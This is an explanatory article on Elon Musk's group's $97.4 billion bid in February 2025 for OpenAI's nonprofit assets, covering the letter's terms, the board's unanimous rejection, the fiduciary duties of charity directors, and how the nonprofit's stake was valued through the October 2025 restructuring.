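# Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's nonprofit and its rejection in February 2025

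## What the nonprofit owned and what Musk's group offered for it

On 10 February 2025 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for all the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the charity that controlled the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the offer the same day on X, Musk's social network, and the charity's board rejected it four days later.

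### A charity on top of a company

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, according to OpenAI's (2024) history of its structure. Musk left the board in February 2018. In counterclaims against him, OpenAI (2025) alleges that he demanded a majority stake in a planned for-profit arm, then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and quit when his co-founders refused both. This is a litigant's account, but *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) also describes a contest over who should lead. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable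 aims.

OpenAI created its for-profit in 2019 because donations could not pay for the computing power that the founders now thought they needed. It was a "capped-profit" company, in which investors' returns stop at a fixed limit and anything above it goes to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their money. In TechCrunch's example from the time, someone who put in $10 million would collect $1 billion before reaching the cap.

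The nonprofit kept control of the business, meaning the legal power to direct it, which is separate from a share of its profits. According to Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, it held this control by owning a small company, OpenAI GP LLC. That company was the general partner of the partnership in which investors and employees held their stakes, and it managed the operating company in which Microsoft had a minority interest. Owning this company let the nonprofit direct everything below it, regardless of how much others had invested.

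According to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, the nonprofit had two things of great value: control of the for-profit and all the profits above the caps. Control gave the nonprofit's board some unusual powers, such as deciding when OpenAI has achieved AGI, at which point the company no longer has to share its technology with Microsoft.

By late 2024 the board wanted to change this arrangement, because investors at the scale it now needed were asking for conventional shares. Under the plan that OpenAI published that December, the for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with ordinary shares whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares in the PBC, at a value that independent financial advisers would determine, and would turn to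 charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The PBC would run the business. Control, in other words, would go. (It did not in the end: according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the version announced in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control.)

A PBC's public purpose is weaker than a charity's. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, called it "purely aspirational" on 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), signed by legal scholars and former OpenAI employees, among others, pointed out that only shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for striking the wrong balance between profit and public purpose, and that shareholders have every reason to sue only when directors put the public purpose ahead of profit.

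A charity has no shareholders to enforce its duties, so the state does. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom Delaware News (2025) described in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has authority because OpenAI operates and holds its charitable assets there. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had opened a review of OpenAI in October 2024. Both officials were already watching what the nonprofit would get for its position when Musk's group became the second prospective buyer.

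### The letter of 10 February

Marc Toberoff (2025), who represents Musk in his lawsuit, emailed the offer to OpenAI's ten directors. It was a letter of intent, which proposes the terms of a purchase and leaves the binding contract to be negotiated later. OpenAI's lawyers filed a copy in court two days later (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion ‘all cash’ OpenAI*), which made the terms public. The four-page letter contains eight numbered clauses, the signature blocks, and an exhibit with the price.

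Toberoff wrote on behalf of a "consortium of investors" and named seven of them. First comes X.AI Corp., usually written xAI, the AI company that Musk founded in 2023 and a direct competitor of OpenAI. The rest are investment firms:

- Baron Capital Group, the firm of the investor Ron Baron
- Valor Management, of Valor Equity Partners
- Atreides Management
- Vy Fund III, of Vy Capital
- Emanuel Capital Management, which belongs with Ari Emanuel, the chief executive of the talent agency Endeavor
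- Eight Partners VC, better known as 8VC

SiliconANGLE's *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI* (2025) helps match the legal names to the people and firms behind them. Toberoff added "and others", without identifying them. A week before the bid, Musk had texted Mark Zuckerberg to ask whether he was open to bidding for "the OpenAI IP" (its intellectual property) "with me and some others". Rogelberg (2026) describes the court records that revealed this exchange in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*. Neither Zuckerberg nor his company, Meta, joined the bid.

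It is not entirely clear who signed the letter. Mathews reported that Musk did, but the typed text of the filed copy does not support this. Musk's name does not appear in the letter, which closes with Toberoff's name. Below it are four signature blocks for buyers and one for OpenAI, none with a typed name or title. In its counterclaims, OpenAI describes the letter as "signed on behalf of" Baron's fund, which is right only if Toberoff's closing counts as a signature for every member of the consortium. It is safest to say that Toberoff submitted the offer for the group and that the typed text identifies no bidder as a signatory.

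### "All assets"

The group proposed to acquire all assets of OpenAI, Inc. Most news reports described the offer differently. Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid* (2025) said the investors were bidding for the AI platform, and the *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, said they were bidding for the nonprofit.

Nobody can buy the nonprofit, because a charity has no shares or owners. In *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*, Goldman (2025) cites Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, who explained that no person or for-profit company can own a nonprofit, but a nonprofit can sell what it owns, as many charitable hospitals have done to commercial chains. The charity's board decides whether to sell, and a sale of this size also involves the attorneys general and the courts.

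If the sale had gone through, OpenAI, Inc. would still have existed, with the same directors and charitable purpose, but it would have held about $97 billion in cash instead of an AI company. It would have had to spend that money on its mission. Michael Wyland, a nonprofit-governance consultant, told Goldman that Musk would have had no say in how the money was spent unless the contract gave him one. An organisation usually takes over a charity by bringing in money and negotiating for a majority of the board seats. Chan Loui, speaking to 80,000 Hours before the terms were public, guessed that Musk might ask for that. Toberoff's letter contains no request for board seats.

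The letter's terms seem at odds with what the group told the press. Musk said in his statement that he wanted OpenAI to go back to being an "open-source, safety-focused force for good", and O'Brien reported, citing Toberoff, that the bidders meant to return it to its original mission as a nonprofit research lab. But a sale on the letter's terms would have moved control of the for-profit from a charity to a group of private investors, including a rival AI company. Nothing in the eight clauses or the exhibit would bind the buyers afterwards to safety, open source or any charitable purpose. The promise to match higher bids, which Obsolete reported as part of the offer, is also missing from both.

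The buyers would chiefly have received the nonprofit's interests in the companies below it, namely the controlling company and the claim on profits above the caps. Most of the staff already worked for the for-profit in 2019, and the business that developed afterwards belonged to it too. Microsoft, the other investors and the employees would presumably have kept their capped stakes, so the price can't be compared directly with a valuation of OpenAI as a whole, such as the $340 billion that SiliconANGLE cited alongside it.

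### The price and its conditions

Toberoff stated the terms tentatively. He put the price at "approximately" $97,375,000,000 and said the buyer "would expect" to acquire the assets for that sum and "anticipates" paying all of it in cash. The group based the figure on a "limited review" of OpenAI's past results and whatever projections it had been able to get. The final price would depend on negotiation, and the legal structure of the deal would depend on tax and other considerations still to be worked out.

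The figure also rested on the buyers' written assumption that OpenAI's public statements about its "ownership and complete control" of the for-profit companies were accurate. The public record supported the claim of control, but ownership was more mixed. Investors and employees held stakes through the same holding company as the nonprofit, and Microsoft held a minority interest in a company below it, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. If a contract with Microsoft or another investor limited what the nonprofit could do, the buyers would have been buying less than they had priced and could have lowered their offer.

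The group addressed financing in one sentence, stating that the deal would not be contingent on third-party debt. Large acquisitions often depend on borrowed money, and a buyer may reserve the right to withdraw if the lenders do, but this group gave up that right. It did not promise to avoid borrowing, and it did not state where the cash would come from or how much each bidder would contribute. OpenAI later emphasized these omissions.

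The buyer also had a second way to withdraw. The whole proposal was subject to due diligence, the inspection of a business before its purchase, with results "satisfactory to Buyer in its sole discretion". The concession on debt therefore offered little protection, because a bidder that failed to raise the money could still withdraw by declaring itself dissatisfied with the books.

During the term of the letter, OpenAI would give the buyer and its representatives access to its facilities, equipment, books and records, on reasonable notice and in business hours, and to particular staff on request. The exhibit also provides for a full legal, tax and financial review, including an audit, of both the nonprofit and the for-profit companies, as well as detailed talks with management and a close look at OpenAI's financial projections, especially the "key drivers of revenue growth".

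Mathews called 10 May 2025 the deadline for accepting or rejecting the offer. More exactly, the letter would lapse on that date unless one of three events ended it sooner: a final contract, a written agreement to drop the matter, or a written refusal from OpenAI. The buyers expected to close within thirty days of finishing their inspection, which looks optimistic. The letter makes the final terms depend on "any necessary consents or approvals" without mentioning the attorneys general, and OpenAI's own restructuring, which Jennings began to examine in October 2024, was not complete until a year later.

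### What a signature would have meant

Toberoff asked the board to sign a copy and return it "as soon as possible". Signing would have placed very different obligations on the two sides.

Under the first clause, the buyers had no duty to complete the purchase without a final contract, which both sides still had to negotiate. They put down no deposit and promised no fee if they withdrew. They committed only to pay their own lawyers and accountants and to accept Texas law and the federal court in Texas for any dispute.

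OpenAI would also have accepted those two terms, along with two more that took effect immediately. It would have had to open its books and make staff available, and to use "reasonable efforts" to keep operating in the ordinary course, consistent with past practice. The second duty is a formality for most companies, but OpenAI was in the middle of a plan to exchange its nonprofit's whole interest for shares, which would be hard to call ordinary. Musk's lawyers could at least have argued that OpenAI had to pause the restructuring until May.

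How firmly these terms would have bound OpenAI is debatable. The first clause also says that the parties' rights and obligations "with respect to the Transaction" will be only those in the final contract, and a lawyer for OpenAI could have read that as covering the duty to give access. But the access clause uses an unqualified "will", and the termination clause would have been unnecessary if there were no obligations to terminate. In any case, OpenAI could have ended the arrangement at any time by refusing in writing. The letter also has no exclusivity clause, so the board could still have talked to other buyers.

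A letter of intent can reasonably leave the price open, since a buyer who has not seen the accounts can hardly commit $97 billion. The difficulty for OpenAI was that a competitor would see them too. Toberoff defined "Buyer" to include xAI, which would have had the same right as the investment firms to inspect OpenAI's records, question its managers and study its projections. The letter has no confidentiality clause. Once it ended, whether by refusal or expiry, only the clause on expenses would have survived, and nothing in the letter would have obliged xAI to return or disregard what it had learned.

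## Why the board could refuse the money

OpenAI never signed the letter. Altman replied on X the day it arrived: "no thank you but we will buy twitter for $9.74 billion", using the site's old name and a tenth of Musk's price. Musk called him a "swindler" and, in a reply to someone else, "Scam Altman", according to NBC New York's *OpenAI rejects Musk's takeover offer*.

Musk's lawyers could use Altman's joke because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board. "It's not up to him," Chan Loui said on 80,000 Hours. She thought he had slipped, and noticed that in later messages he referred to what the board would do. Altman was only one of ten directors on that board, and as the for-profit's chief executive he had an obvious interest in who controlled it.

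### The filings of 12 February

The bid came during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 4 February Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had heard his request for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the restructuring while the case was pending, but she had not yet ruled. On 12 February OpenAI asked her to add the offer to the record. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Elon Musk's $97 billion offer for OpenAI's assets lands in Oakland*, OpenAI argued that the offer showed his request was "an improper bid to undermine a competitor". OpenAI also accused Musk of contradicting himself by offering to buy its assets. His central claim, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $97.4 Billion OpenAI Bid in Court Filings* (2025) reported, was that those assets can't be "transferred away" for "private gain".

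Musk's lawyers answered before the day was out. They called the offer "entirely irrelevant" to the injunction. It would matter, they argued, only if the judge refused to stop the restructuring and OpenAI then went ahead with the approval of the tax authorities and both attorneys general. Musk would withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted its conversion and took down the "for sale" sign. They also brought up Altman's post, complaining that he had rejected the offer "unilaterally" before the board had seen it. So Musk was fighting to keep his own offer out of the case, and OpenAI, which wanted nothing to do with the offer, was fighting to get it in. (Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction on 4 March.)

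### The refusal of 14 February

Bret Taylor, the board's chair, announced the decision two days after the filings. He said OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the bid Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition". He added that any reorganization would strengthen the nonprofit.

William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, formally refused the bid in a short letter to Toberoff, which Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer* quotes at length. Savitt wrote that Musk's court filing had added "new material conditions", which made it apparent that the bid was "in fact not a bid at all". He also wrote that the proposal, "even as first presented", was not in the best interests of OpenAI's mission, and that the board's decision was unanimous.

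Savitt was partly right about the conditions. Nothing in the letter of 10 February made the purchase depend on the restructuring, but two days later Musk's lawyers told a judge that the offer mattered only if the restructuring went through. Still, a promise to withdraw if the owner decides not to sell doesn't make an offer unreal, since most bidders would have to withdraw in that case anyway. The refusal rests legally on the mission, because that ground would hold even if Savitt had misread the court filing. His letter also ended Toberoff's letter of intent, under clause 7 of that document, about twelve weeks early.

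It is harder to judge how carefully the directors looked at the offer in those four days. In its counterclaims, OpenAI describes a formal review in which the board met to discuss the letter and what to do if Musk escalated, commissioned legal and financial analyses of the terms, and took briefings from senior employees. OpenAI had a reason to make the review sound thorough, since it was listing the cost among the harms it attributed to Musk. It also maintains that it had recognised the bid as a feint. Still, a board would take these steps if it expected an attorney general to ask later how it had reached its decision.

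### When directors must take the best price

The argument that the board was free to refuse has three premises:

1. The duty to take the best price exists for the benefit of shareholders.
2. OpenAI, Inc. has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose.
3. In the directors' honest judgment, selling to this buyer would serve that purpose worse than not selling.

If all three hold, the directors may say no to $97 billion, or to more.

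The directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of care and loyalty, to the company and its shareholders. Sometimes this duty obliges them to sell to the highest bidder. That rule goes back to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986). Revlon's directors had ended a contest between two bidders by signing an agreement with one of them, partly to protect the company's lenders. The court ruled against the directors. It held that once the company's break-up was inevitable, their role was to be "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders", and that they should not have been concerned with anyone else's interests while the auction was under way.

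The rule applies when a company is sold or otherwise changes control, and requires reasonable steps to get the best available price, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. A board that has not put its company up for sale need not negotiate over an unsolicited proposal, according to the Penn State Law Review article *Brief Introduction to Fiduciary Duties of Directors under Delaware Law*. Joel Fleming, a securities litigator, told CNBC that even directors of for-profit companies "typically don't face legal exposure" when they refuse an offer, and that nonprofit directors face even less risk.

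An ordinary board with no plans to give up control of its business could therefore have rejected Musk's bid without much trouble. OpenAI's board already had such plans, and if the nonprofit had had shareholders, they could have argued with some force that the auction had already begun. That is why it matters legally that OpenAI, Inc. is a charity.

### What a charity's directors owe

The leading Delaware authority is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which arose from a feud among four siblings over their family's foundation. The court held that people who control a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". It also held that judges may not second-guess the wisdom of their facially valid decisions, just as they may not second-guess ordinary business judgments. But directors have no power to take an action that plainly threatens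 the charity's goals.

The Delaware court did not have to decide what a charity's board should do with a rich takeover offer, and it remarked that the siblings' quarrel was nothing like a takeover. Applying its principle to Musk's bid is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one. Andrew Nussbaum, counsel to OpenAI's board, drew it in strong terms, saying that the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission and that it was "not up to a competitor" to decide what served it (quoted in Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is not for sale*). "Sole" goes a little too far, because the court named the protection of assets alongside the advancement of goals.

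Suppose a buyer had offered $400 billion, about four times Musk's figure, and announced that it would drop all safety work and sell the technology to anyone who paid. Directors of an ordinary company that was already up for sale would find this very hard to turn down, because their shareholders would take the money and have no further stake in what the buyer did. OpenAI's directors would have to decide whether a charity with $400 billion to give away and no say over the technology would serve the mission better than one with far less money that kept control. The money would matter a good deal, since the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation lets it pursue its purpose by funding AI research as well as by doing it. But the board could reasonably conclude that no programme of grants would make up for what the buyer intended, and a court would probably not overturn that conclusion.

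If the same $400 billion came from a buyer who accepted binding commitments to the mission, refusing would be much harder to defend, because the directors would be giving up an enormous sum for the charity's work and protecting very little. Price therefore matters to a charity's board as a means to the charity's purpose. Musk's actual offer fell somewhere between these two cases, since his group had talked publicly about safety and open source but had not bound itself to either in writing.

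Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that the board had to consider the bid, because it had "opened the market" by announcing that it would compensate the nonprofit for its interest, but did not have to accept it. She said the board could weigh the money, the effect on the charitable purpose and whether the offer was credible, and would need to provide some analysis of its reasons. Horwitz likewise told Goldman that the decision was "up to the board of the nonprofit".

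Apart from the attorneys general, hardly anyone could have challenged the refusal. Chan Loui thought Musk might add a claim that the directors had breached their duties by rejecting his bid. But Musk was not a shareholder and was no longer a director. According to a pre-trial filing by OpenAI (2026), the court dismissed the three claims he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, ruling that he had no standing to seek remedies for it.

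### The board's own plan

The premise most open to dispute is that the sale would have harmed the mission. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui, doubted that the board could argue this, because the nonprofit would have kept the same purpose and had much more money. A good reply is that the purpose concerns how AGI turns out for humanity, and a charity with $97 billion and no control over any AI developer may have less influence over that than a poorer charity that controls OpenAI. Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position inside the company "in a way priceless".

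The same argument also counts against the board's own plan to give up that control and turn the nonprofit to general charitable work. Chan Loui pointed out that a charity may change its purpose only if the old one has become illegal, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. She thought OpenAI could at most argue that its purpose had become impracticable because investors would not fund a company controlled by a charity, and she called even that "a very tough hurdle".

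In 1999, a New York court blocked a similar change, refusing to let a specialist hospital in Manhattan sell nearly all its assets. According to LexPlug's *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer*, the board had to show both that the price was fair and that the sale would promote the hospital's purposes, and it could sell to fund a new mission only as a last resort. Becker's ASC Review's *The Tax-Exempt Board Fiduciary Duties* notes that the court did not fault the board for failing to find the highest bidder. New York law does not bind a Delaware charity, but the court's reasoning supports a board that puts mission above price when it turns a buyer away. It also makes it harder for the same board to justify parting with its main asset and doing something else.

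OpenAI could answer that the two transfers differed because Musk's bid would have put a rival in charge, while the plan would have passed control to a PBC with the same stated mission. But a stated mission binds a PBC only weakly, so this difference offers limited reassurance.

### "Selling it to themselves"

Toberoff made the main objection on the day of the refusal. In a statement carried by BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Board Rejects $97.4 Billion Musk Bid to Take Company*, he said the charity's assets were for sale because the reorganization was itself a sale, in which OpenAI's leaders were "just selling it to themselves at a fraction" of Musk's price. He had written to both attorneys general on 7 January, a month before the bid, asking them to open the bidding to outsiders.

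*Directors' Duty to Obtain a Fair Price* (Tower, 1997), a study of nonprofit hospital sales to commercial chains, separates the decision to sell from the terms of the sale. Most legal authorities give directors wide discretion over whether to sell. Once they do sell, they should seek competing bids and get the maximum price for the charitable assets. Tower distrusted independent appraisals as a substitute for bids, because the managers who stand to gain from a deal often choose the appraiser and supply the figures. He proposed that courts instead apply the "entire fairness" test, which they use when a controlling shareholder buys out the minority and which covers both the price and how the parties reached it. He conceded that the ordinary rules were laxer.

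Both sides can find support in *Oberly v. Kirby*. Besides the family feud, the case concerned a share swap between the foundation and a company whose chairman was also the foundation's president. The foundation's lawyer had no authority to look for other buyers, and the foundation never hired an investment bank to assess the terms. The Delaware Supreme Court still found the deal fundamentally fair, so a charity can deal with insiders without holding an auction. But the foundation and the company swapped shares at public market prices. Control of OpenAI has no market price, so an outsider's bid is harder to dismiss as evidence of its value.

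OpenAI replied that there was no sale. In its counterclaims, it objects to the word "conversion" because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would exchange one economic interest for another. This answers the suggestion that the charity was being wound up, but not Toberoff's point about price, because an owner can be short-changed in an exchange as easily as in a sale. The reply also covers only the economic interest, although the nonprofit was going to give up control as well.

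Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told Bloomberg that the board was on "perfectly solid footing to say no" but could not ignore what the bid implied about the value of the nonprofit's assets. Chan Loui told Goldman that if the directors did not want to pay the nonprofit that much, "they have to explain why it's not worth that" or show that they were offering something better.

### Two charges of inconsistency

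Musk's position is easier to reconcile than OpenAI made it sound. A person can believe that a charity should keep its assets and also that, if it must sell them, it should get the full price. Lawyers often plead in the alternative like this, and his offer to withdraw fits the pattern. But he made that offer late, in reply to a filing that had just pointed out the contradiction. A full price also addresses only half of his complaint. If private owners should not have these assets, xAI and six investment firms should not have them either, whatever they pay.

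OpenAI told the judge that the bid contradicted Musk's beliefs about charitable assets, but it weakened that argument by then telling Toberoff that the offer was not a bid at all. If the offer was only a manoeuvre, it is poor evidence of what Musk thinks private buyers may own, though it is decent evidence of his motives.

The charge that OpenAI was inconsistent in saying "not for sale" is more serious than the charge of inconsistency against Musk, which bears on whether a judge should trust him to defend the charity. OpenAI's inconsistency concerns what the charity was going to receive. Even if Musk had never meant to pay, the board would have had to get fair value for any control it gave up.

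## Whether the nonprofit's stake was being undervalued

The usual test of such an exchange is fair market value, the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both were informed and neither had to deal. Unlike a listed share, the nonprofit's interest had no market price, because nobody had ever traded it. Investors in OpenAI's funding rounds had instead bought a share of profits up to a cap, without control. According to Obsolete, those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish restructuring within two years. They were therefore partly paying for a company in which the nonprofit had already given up its position.

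### Pricing control and the profits above a cap

Suppose OpenAI pays out V in profits over its lifetime, and the caps on its investors' and employees' profits add up to K. Investors and employees receive everything up to K. The nonprofit receives V − K if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. This is simplified, since investors had separate caps. The nonprofit's claim behaves like a call option, a right to buy at a fixed price, which pays nothing unless the market price rises above that level.

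In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that OpenAI would pay others about $272 billion before the nonprofit received anything, though Mowshowitz thinks the estimate was low. In an invented example, OpenAI has a 98% chance of paying out $200 billion in total and a 2% chance of paying out $5 trillion. The nonprofit would get nothing in the first case and about $4.7 trillion in the second, so its claim would be worth about $95 billion on average, close to Musk's price. If the chance of the larger payout were 10%, the claim would be worth about $473 billion. Discounting for time and risk would lower both figures, but an appraiser could still reach almost any answer by adjusting the odds of an event with no precedent. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told Obsolete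 that if AGI were five years away, control "could be worth almost infinite amounts of money".

Control of a company needs to be priced separately from a share of its profits. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays extra for the power to direct the company, an amount called a control premium. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, put the usual premium at 20–30% of a company's value and the highest at about 70%. He applied these percentages to the $300 billion valuation that OpenAI was then discussing with investors and got a range of $60 billion to $210 billion. The usual premiums give only $60 billion to $90 billion, and the higher figures depend on exceptional cases.

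The rule of thumb also fits OpenAI badly. Buyers normally pay for control because they expect to make more money with it. The nonprofit's control mattered partly because it allowed the nonprofit to forgo money, for example by delaying a product, and a commercial buyer would pay very little for that power.

By Lovely's figures, Musk's bid could also have been too low, even if it was higher than OpenAI's planned payment. His group was bidding for both control and the profits above the caps. If control alone was worth $60–90 billion, the bid left only $7–37 billion for all the profits OpenAI might ever earn above them.

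### The call for an auction

Before the bid, the public had only press reports of what the nonprofit would get, two of which Obsolete cites. In October 2024, The Information reported a stake of at least 25% in the new company, with 25% then worth $37.5 billion. In late January 2025, the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit might receive only about $30 billion, though the price was not final. Lovely noted that OpenAI might want a low number because it could not offer future investors any share that it gave to the nonprofit.

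In a letter of 7 January, Toberoff asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to provide for competitive bidding so that the market would determine what the charitable assets were worth, according to Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* (2025). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that Musk was "engaging in lawfare", as Deccan Herald (2025) reported, and OpenAI kept its plan to use independent financial advisers.

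The consumer group Public Citizen, which had been writing to the attorneys general about OpenAI since January 2024, also pressed the point. It argued that anyone who took control of the company should pay a premium for it to a wholly separate charity. The Markup (2025) describes the precedent, Blue Cross of California, which moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Jennings told the court in December 2024 that she would review whether the restructuring met Delaware's "entire fairness" test.

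Musk's group bid $97.4 billion, but no auction took place. A single bid is much less informative about the stake's value than an auction, in which rival buyers test one another's estimates.

### The bid against OpenAI's valuations

How generous the $97.375 billion bid looks depends on which valuation of OpenAI it is compared with. *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems* (Nolan, 2025) gives a valuation of $157 billion for the October 2024 round and up to $300 billion for the round under discussion in February, in which OpenAI hoped to raise up to $40 billion. Subtracting the full $40 billion from $300 billion leaves a valuation of $260 billion before the new investment.

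| Valuation | When it applied | New money | Musk's bid as a share | Value of a 25% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $157 billion | October 2024 round | Included | 62% | $39 billion |
| $260 billion | Talks in early 2025 | Excluded | 37% | $65 billion |
| $300 billion | Talks in early 2025 | Included | 32% | $75 billion |

The Information's $37.5 billion is 25% of $150 billion, roughly the October valuation without the $6.6 billion that investors were adding. For February, $260 billion is the better measure, because the nonprofit's interest was in the company before new investors added cash. But that price was still under negotiation on the day of the bid, and the last completed round had valued OpenAI at $157 billion. OpenAI announced the new round at the end of March, at $300 billion including the new money.

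The simple argument for undervaluation is that Musk's group offered $97.4 billion for an interest that OpenAI was planning to exchange for $30–40 billion. Nearly half of that gap comes from comparing figures from different months, since the value of a 25% stake had grown from $37.5 billion to $65 billion by February. Timing is a weaker explanation for the Financial Times figure of $30 billion, which dates from late January and is only about 12% of a $260 billion valuation. If that report was right, the planned payment looks low even without comparing it to Musk's bid.

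The bid has other weaknesses as evidence of value. The letter did not bind the group to pay, so the group could name a high figure at little risk. A rival might also have offered more than the interest was worth to an ordinary buyer in order to direct OpenAI or slow it down, and fair market value should not include the extra amount one particular competitor would pay for that. If the group only wanted to cause disruption, its figure was not a real price. On the other hand, the group had not seen OpenAI's internal accounts, and buyers in that position often open low, so the bid could have been above or below fair market value.

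The bid was poor evidence of what the nonprofit's interest was worth. Regulators could still use it, without trusting the bidder, to make OpenAI's advisers defend their assumptions about the caps and control, and that seems the right use for it. Nolan pointed out that California could try to block the restructuring if it judged the payment too low in light of the bid.

### The argument that control has no price

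In December 2024, Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored an AI safety bill in California, filed a brief supporting Musk's position. It argued that control over the development of AGI is a "priceless" charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell for any sum. According to Obsolete, Encode based its case on OpenAI's own statements that AGI would be "built exactly once" and might change society so much that money lost its value. If so, no payment could make up for losing the legal duty to put the public first when that duty mattered most.

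This argument would rule out a sale at $400 billion as firmly as one at $40 billion, including a sale to Musk's group, so it is not really about undervaluation. Its weak point is that the nonprofit's control may have given it little power in practice. The nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, but after employees and investors revolted, it took him back within five days. A board that can't use its power protects the public less than the documents suggest. Still, an attorney general can enforce a power that exists on paper, and the board could not easily have recovered that power once it was gone.

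### Keeping control and exchanging the rest

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, while the for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta about a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, also credits civic leaders and the attorneys general.

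The decision to keep the nonprofit in control meant that nobody owed it a control premium. It still had to be decided how many ordinary shares the nonprofit should get in exchange for its claim to profits above the caps. Musk's $97.4 billion bid covered both control and that claim, so it no longer matched the transaction.

In September, OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. Public Citizen, as it had before the bid, wanted the attorneys general to direct the payment to new, independent charities. The attorneys general did not do so, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received the payment when the restructuring closed on 28 October.

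The Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. That implies the company is worth about $500 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's 27% stake was worth $135 billion, which implies the same value. Employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It receives these shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases the further the price is above that level. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but does not give the formula.

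The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time. Jennings and Bonta set further conditions before agreeing not to object. On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board. The PBC must also give the Foundation access to its research, models and staff.

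The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) ties the Foundation's control to a special class of shares, Class N, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. The Foundation must notify Bonta's office 21 days before it consents to a change of control. This arrangement depends a good deal on the board's independence, and at closing seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of the company they oversee. The conditions required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board.

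### Whether 26% was enough

Neither attorney general published a valuation that outsiders could check. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), lawyers from Pillsbury to support her negotiators. She named fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as one of her aims, but her announcement includes no figure for what the nonprofit gave up. Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit when he agreed not to object.

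Levine's estimate of the caps allows a rough comparison, which leaves out the warrant and treats the new shares as 26% of all the profits OpenAI ever pays out.

| Total profits paid out | Old claim, above $272 billion | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

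Below about $368 billion, the Foundation is better off with its new shares; above that, it is increasingly worse off. If the true caps were higher, the break-even point would be proportionally higher. The Foundation gained a more dependable asset but gave up most of its claim on an enormous success, the outcome the capped-profit structure was meant to share. The warrant returns some of that claim, but only after the share price rises tenfold, which would value the company at about $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same.

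Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for over $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. He accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but saw no reason to lift the caps for people who had already invested on the old terms. This seems to me the best point against the deal, and it does not depend on any forecast about AGI.

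A commenter under his post replied that recent investors had invested expecting a normal company, and that OpenAI would be worth less than the 26% if it didn't become one. That may be true of the investors with a right to a refund. But Mowshowitz doubted that people who had invested at a valuation under $200 billion would ask for their money back when the company was worth $500 billion.

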